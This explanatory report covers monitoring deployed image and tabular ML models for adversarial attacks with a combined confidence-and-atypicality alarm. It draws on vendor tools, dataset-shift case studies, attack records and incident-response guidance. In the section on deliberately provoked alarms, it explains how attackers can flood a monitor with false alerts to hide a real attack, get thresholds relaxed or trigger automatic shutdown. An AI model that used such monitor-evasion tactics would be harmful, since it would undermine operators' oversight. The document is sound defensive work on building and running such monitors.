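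These results support measuring atypicality in the later layers of a network. They are weak evidence about live traffic, because every image in the suspicious set was an attack. AWS says the monitor's score on normal validation data is usually close to zero, but gives no false-positive rate from customers' systems. The monitor also records the model's outputs, but the test does not use the model's confidence.

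The tutorial mistakenly tells readers to conclude that two sets differ if the p-value is greater than 5%, when it should be less than 5%. An operator who followed this instruction literally would get alarms on about 95% of normal windows and none on the clearest attacks.

Seldon's *Deployment* guide sets up three detectors, for outliers, adversarial examples and drift. Its example sets the adversarial threshold so that 95% of normal images fall below it. At a million harmless images a day, that would produce about 50,000 false alarms. The drift detector waits for 5,000 inputs before each test, so a short attack could be over before the test runs.

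Seldon's adversarial score also rises when images are noisy or blurred, and it rises further as the damage gets worse. Seldon treats this as a benefit, because operators can use the score to check whether drift is harming the model, and it suggests combining detectors for the same purpose. For an operator looking for attackers, however, an alarm labelled "adversarial" may be caused by ordinary image damage, such as blur from a dirty lens.

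None of these recommendations or products requires confidence to fall and atypicality to rise together before raising an alert, and none comes with error rates for such a rule in live use. Evidence from live use is also scarce for other monitoring methods. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. Forty-five of those 78 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and nine reported tests in live production.

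Vendors often publish usage figures instead. One company in the review reports monitoring more than 10 billion predictions, which suggests its software can handle heavy traffic but doesn't show how many of its alarms were right.

### Harmless events that can look like attacks

A well-known case of a deployed model being disrupted without an attack comes from medicine. Hospitals use models to warn staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes how the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a widely used sepsis model in April 2020 because it was giving spurious alerts. The COVID-19 pandemic had changed which patients were in the hospital and how fever related to bacterial sepsis.

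Finlayson and colleagues did not report the model's confidence or an atypicality score, so one can only infer whether the combined alarm would also have gone off. Atypicality probably rose, since the patients had changed. Whether confidence fell depends on how far the risk estimates moved. If a patient's estimated risk rises from 2% to 10%, the model's confidence in "no sepsis" falls from 98% to 90%. If the estimate jumps to 98%, the model is as confident as before, but in the opposite answer. An increase in moderate risk estimates could therefore have set off the combined alarm, and a hospital that took it as evidence of an attack would have wasted time looking for an attacker.

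Faults in data pipelines, the software that collects and prepares a model's inputs, can have similar effects. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music-streaming service's model that predicts which customers will cancel, using inputs that include each customer's recorded activity. If customers listen less, their recorded activity falls and more of them will cancel. Recorded activity also falls if the software fails to match customers to their listening records and fills in zeros, but those customers are no more likely to cancel than before.

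If the customers have changed, the model may need retraining, but the matching fault needs to be repaired. Retraining on the zeros would lead the model to treat many active, loyal customers as inactive.

Leest and colleagues simulated both causes to see what happens when an operator assumes the wrong one. They used two methods that estimate a model's current performance without new labels. Importance weighting assumes that the customers have changed, so it gives more weight to old, labelled records that resemble the current ones. Optimal transport assumes that only the recording has changed, so it pairs each current record with an old one and keeps the old label. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate. The first column shows the error from assuming that performance had not changed.

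| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behavior | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording fault in half of the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption about the cause was right, but did worse than assuming no change when that assumption was wrong. When both causes were present, assuming no change gave the best estimate of the three. An operator who relies on a guess about the cause can therefore end up with a worse estimate than one who ignores the change.

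These were simulated faults, and the researchers did not test for attacks. The recording fault still illustrates a problem for the combined alarm, which would not identify the fault whether or not it went off. If the model has learned that inactive customers nearly always cancel, the zeros may make it more confident, in which case the alarm will not go off. If zero activity conflicts with a customer's other details, confidence may fall while atypicality rises, and the alarm will go off.

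#### Why detecting a change does not reveal its cause

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers, counts new situations, random noise, corrupted data, gradual drift and adversarial attacks as out-of-distribution inputs. Any of these could produce a high atypicality score. Low confidence helps narrow down the cause only if some of them leave confidence unchanged.

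*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) describes a website whose monitor reports a sudden drop in page visits by younger users. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily changed the mix of visitors, in which case the operator can wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger users behave, which calls for retraining. Or someone may have changed the format of the data while other values went out of date, which calls for a repair. To tell these apart, an engineer needs information that isn't in the model's inputs or outputs: the marketing calendar, news of the market, the pipeline's error logs and a record of when each value was last updated.

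A second signal from the same model does not fill that gap, because a fault in the pipeline can affect both signals.

Naveed and colleagues found the same difficulty across the industry. In their 2026 review, 31 sources reported difficulty finding which part of a system had caused a problem, more than reported any other challenge. Unclear responsibilities and missing skills came next, with 30. Most detection and alerting was automatic, but people still did much of the investigation. The reviewers also list grouping related alerts from one failure as an unsolved problem. The combined alarm does a little of this by turning two alerts into one.

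Leest and colleagues also warn in their 2025 review that some failures cause no detectable shift, so a lack of alerts does not prove that the model is working.

### What recorded attacks show, and which attacks go unrecorded

Records of real attacks suggest that attackers often use simpler methods than researchers do. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) examined 100 phishing pages, which imitate a trusted company's website to steal passwords. A security company's machine-learning detector, which looked at images of web pages, had been unsure about these pages. The attackers had used tricks such as blurring, cropping or stretching a company's logo, or changing how its name appeared. Anyone can make these changes with ordinary software, without the calculations behind FGSM or PGD.

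The detector's low confidence was useful in the study because it helped people find pages that needed a closer look, some of which were phishing. This differs from watching average confidence over a window, because each uncertain page could go to an analyst even if the rest of the traffic looked normal.

The study gives less support for also requiring high atypicality before raising an alarm. Its evidence about confidence comes from how the researchers chose the pages, and they did not report atypicality scores. A badly stretched logo would presumably be atypical for the model, but a page with a slightly different font might not be, and an alarm that required both signals could have missed that page.

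The choice of pages also limits what they show about attacks in general, because selecting uncertain pages leaves out any phishing page that the detector confidently classified as harmless. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 phishing pages get past a detector, which is unsure about 40 of them and confidently wrong about 60. Analysts review the uncertain pages and recognise 36 as phishing, while users report four of the other 60. The company now has a record of 40 attacks, 90% of which caused low confidence, although the true share was 40%. An engineer who tested the confidence alarm on these records would greatly overestimate its detection rate.

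The same selection could make attackers look less sophisticated than they are. Analysts recognise crude changes more easily, and a carefully optimised attack that fools both the model and the analyst is never recorded. Apruzzese and colleagues have good evidence that simple attacks work against a deployed system, but it is much harder to judge from such evidence how common advanced attacks are.

Companies may also detect an attack without recognising it as one. IBM makes this argument in *From SOC to AI-SOC*, an article on security operations centres, the teams that watch for attacks on an organisation. It says companies nearly always treat unexpected model behaviour as an engineering problem, so data scientists adjust the model and other engineers inspect the pipeline, but nobody asks whether an attacker caused the change. IBM lists unstable confidence and repetitive queries among possible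 signs of an attack. It gives no data for any of this and sells security products, so its account is best treated as a plausible explanation for missing records.

Microsoft points out that AI systems often keep few logs, delete them early or remove users' identities to protect privacy, which makes it harder to work out later what an attacker did. Companies may also keep confirmed attacks secret, because publishing them can embarrass the company and help other attackers.

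These gaps also affect false-alarm figures. Suppose an operator investigates 100 alarms, confirms five attacks, traces 35 alarms to harmless causes and never explains the other 60. The precision could be anywhere from 5%, if all 60 were harmless, to 65%, if all were attacks. Many teams would close the 60 as false alarms and report 5%. Recording them as unexplained would be more accurate, and later evidence might explain some of them.

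Detection rates are even harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many attacks went undetected. An operator can address this by running a known number of its own attacks on the live system, with suitable safeguards, and counting how many trigger an alert. But the result applies only to the kinds of attack the operator tried, and real attackers may use others.

### What false alarms cost, and how an attacker can cause them

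In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed and interviewed staff in security operations centres, who described high rates of false alarms that they had to check by hand. Many came from what the researchers call benign triggers, where the tool correctly detected the behavior it was looking for but the behavior had a legitimate explanation.

A harmless distribution shift, such as one caused by a customer installing new cameras, can trigger the combined alarm. Confidence has really fallen and atypicality has really risen, so improving the measurements will not remove the alert. The analyst needs to know about the new cameras to recognize it as a false alarm.

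This knowledge is often hard to find. In their 2025 review, Leest and colleagues report that engineers tend to invent monitoring rules for each new model, such as an alert if the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent, and that they may record the reasons only in chat messages or personal notes. An analyst on the night shift may then be unable to learn why a threshold exists or which changes are normal. Leest and colleagues say that without this knowledge, operators set thresholds badly and statistical tests produce too many alerts.

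False alarms also add up across models. In the earlier example, the combined alarm went off about once every five days, which one engineer could manage. A company with 200 such models would get 40 alerts a day. At half an hour each, checking them would take 20 hours a day, or two and a half full-time analysts, mostly to confirm that nothing was wrong. Because attacks are rare, an analyst could work for months without seeing one.

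Microsoft advises staff to report possible incidents early, because an unnecessary report does little harm and a late one can do a great deal. This advice suits a person who has noticed something strange, but not an automatic alarm that goes off 40 times a day, since the small burdens add up and analysts start to pay less attention. Microsoft also notes that AI incidents can expose staff to violent or exploitative material, so reviewing samples may be distressing as well as slow.

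#### Alarms that an attacker provokes on purpose

An attacker can exploit this limited attention. Sethi and Kantardzic warn that attackers may deliberately trigger a sensitive detector, and this applies to the combined alarm too. In the worked example with windows of 1,000 inputs, 55 pictures like the altered photograph are enough to set it off, even if they achieve nothing else. Eight such alarms in a day would take 440 pictures, about 0.3% of the service's traffic, and would occupy an analyst for four hours at half an hour each.

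Requiring both signals gives little protection here. About 50 of the same pictures would set off the atypicality alarm alone, and the attacker would need only about five more to trigger both signals. The second signal does stop some careless attempts, such as those using random noise, which may be very atypical without lowering confidence much. But a mixture of strange and ambiguous pictures would still trigger both.

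Besides getting chosen pictures into the data for retraining, the attacker can profit from the false alarms in several ways:

- The attacker can hide a real attack among them, hoping that tired analysts will dismiss it with the rest.
- The operator may relax the thresholds. If the confidence threshold in the example moves from 0.90 to 0.88, an attacker can send 108 altered pictures per window instead of 54 without reaching it.
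- If the alarm automatically shuts down the model, the attacker can take the service offline with 55 pictures.

The automatic shutdown is the easiest of these to prevent. OWASP warns that overly aggressive responses can disrupt legitimate use, and advises operators to match the response to how certain they are of an attack. Limits on each account also make alarms harder to trigger. If an account can send only 20 pictures per window, the attacker needs at least three accounts to trigger the alarm, and all three show up when an analyst breaks the alert down by account.

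Grouping alarms also helps, because an analyst can investigate eight alarms in a day as one case if they come from the same accounts or the same kind of picture. The monitor should keep recording new windows while that case is open. Otherwise, a false alarm could hide an attack that follows it.

### From an alert to a response

When the combined alarm goes off, the operator knows that both averages have moved and needs to find out why. In the opening case, for example, average confidence fell from 0.92 to 0.88 and average atypicality rose from 2.0 to 2.8 in ten minutes. It makes sense to start with quick checks that can explain many alerts and leave slower ones, such as labelling, until later.

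The first step is to check for recent releases and data faults. OWASP recommends logging every deployment or rollback of a model, and every change to its parameters, prompts or safeguards. If a new version went live two minutes before the signals moved, it is a likely cause. The engineer can test this by sending a stored set of normal pictures through the current system. If they get lower confidence and higher atypicality than they used to, the system has changed. If they get their usual scores, the cause is more likely to be in the new traffic. The stored pictures have to enter at the start of the pipeline, or the test will miss a fault in an early step. Error logs and missing values are also worth checking.

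A recent release does not rule out an attack. The attacker may have found a weakness in the new version, or the timing may be a coincidence.

**2. Breaking the alert down by account and source**

Suppose two accounts sent 90 of the 100 strange pictures and nothing else. Without those accounts, average confidence in the window is 0.916 and average atypicality is 2.09, both well within their thresholds, so the investigation can concentrate on two customers. If the strange pictures instead come from hundreds of long-standing accounts that all use the same phone model, a software update on the phone is a better explanation.

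Neither pattern is conclusive, because a new customer with unusual but legitimate pictures would also stand out, and an attacker can spread pictures over many accounts. Stateful detection compares queries with one another, which can reveal an attacker's search that doesn't show up in the account totals. This comparison depends on logs that identify the user and session, both of which are on CoSAI's list.

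**3. Inspect samples.** The inputs that lowered confidence may not be the ones that raised atypicality, so an analyst should look at some of each, plus a few chosen at random. AWS's monitor helps by saving the 100 inputs that contributed most to its alarm. In AWS's test, the model labelled a camel as a panda and a jellyfish as an orange. Such mistakes are easy to see and stranger than the usual confusion between similar animals.

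An ordinary-looking picture with a plausible label is weaker evidence. AWS notes that people cannot see small adversarial changes, and an attacker may choose a believable wrong label. But fog, a dirty lens or a new type of product should be obvious within a few samples.

Suspicious inputs can also be run through a second model with a different design and different training data, which may not make the same mistakes. If, for example, the two models normally disagree on 4% of inputs but disagree on 60% of the suspicious ones, the deployed model is probably making mistakes, although unfamiliar harmless pictures could have the same effect. Agreement is weaker evidence that the deployed model is right, because adversarial examples that fool one model often fool others.

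Seldon's detector needs less computation and compares the same classifier's answers on the picture and on a rebuilt copy. In Seldon's test, accuracy on attacked pictures rose from almost zero to well over 80% when the classifier used the copies. The test attacks did not target the rebuilding step, so an attacker who knows about it may do better.

**5. Labeling some cases** with the correct answers is the only way to tell whether the model is failing. Fifty pictures chosen at random from the window would include only about five of the 100 strange ones, so most of the sample should come from the suspicious group. Even a small sample can be useful. If the model was right about all of 30 randomly chosen suspicious pictures, its error rate in that group is probably below 10%.

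Some outcomes can't be labelled by looking at the input. Leest and colleagues (2026) point out that a bank may learn about fraud only after a customer complains, and about an unpaid loan only after months. Operators of models that predict such outcomes have to rely more on the earlier steps. Leest and colleagues also warn that the size of a shift does not show how much harm it does. A large group of missing values may hardly affect a model, while a short delay in updating one important value may do serious damage.

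The response to an alarm should be proportionate to the problem. If a bad release caused the alarm, the operator can roll the release back. If the inputs have shifted harmlessly and the model still answers correctly, the operator can add the new traffic to the baseline. If the model is failing on harmless inputs, people may have to take over some decisions until engineers have retrained it.

If an attack is possible but unproven, slowing the suspicious accounts is a good first measure because it leaves time to investigate and is quick and easy to reverse if the customer is honest. OWASP calculates that an attack that needs 10,000 queries would take about a week at one query a minute. Clear evidence of an attack justifies blocking the accounts, adding filters or returning to a safer version of the model.

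The operator can act before finishing these steps. Microsoft advises containing harm first and investigating in parallel. It aims to reduce active harm within the first hour, extend the protection to related cases over the next 24 hours and then fix the underlying weakness. How quickly to act depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A service that sorts holiday photographs can wait for samples and labels, while one that checks identities for bank accounts might send all low-confidence cases to a person as soon as the alarm goes off.

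However, quick action can destroy evidence. CoSAI recommends copying logs and the state of the model before containing an attack. When the alarm fires, the system can automatically save the inputs, outputs, model version and the two scores for that window. The company has to decide beforehand how saving this data fits with its privacy rules and how long it may keep it.

Someone also needs the authority to respond to a suspected attack. In CoSAI's example of dividing responsibilities, machine-learning engineers take a model offline and an incident commander is accountable for the decision. Without such an arrangement, an analyst who suspects an attack at night may be unable to do anything about it.

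When closing a case, the operator should record the cause, the evidence for it and the time spent. If the cause is still unknown, the operator should record that. After a few dozen alerts, the operator can see which harmless events repeatedly set off the alarm, and whether the second signal removes enough false alarms to justify the attacks it may miss.
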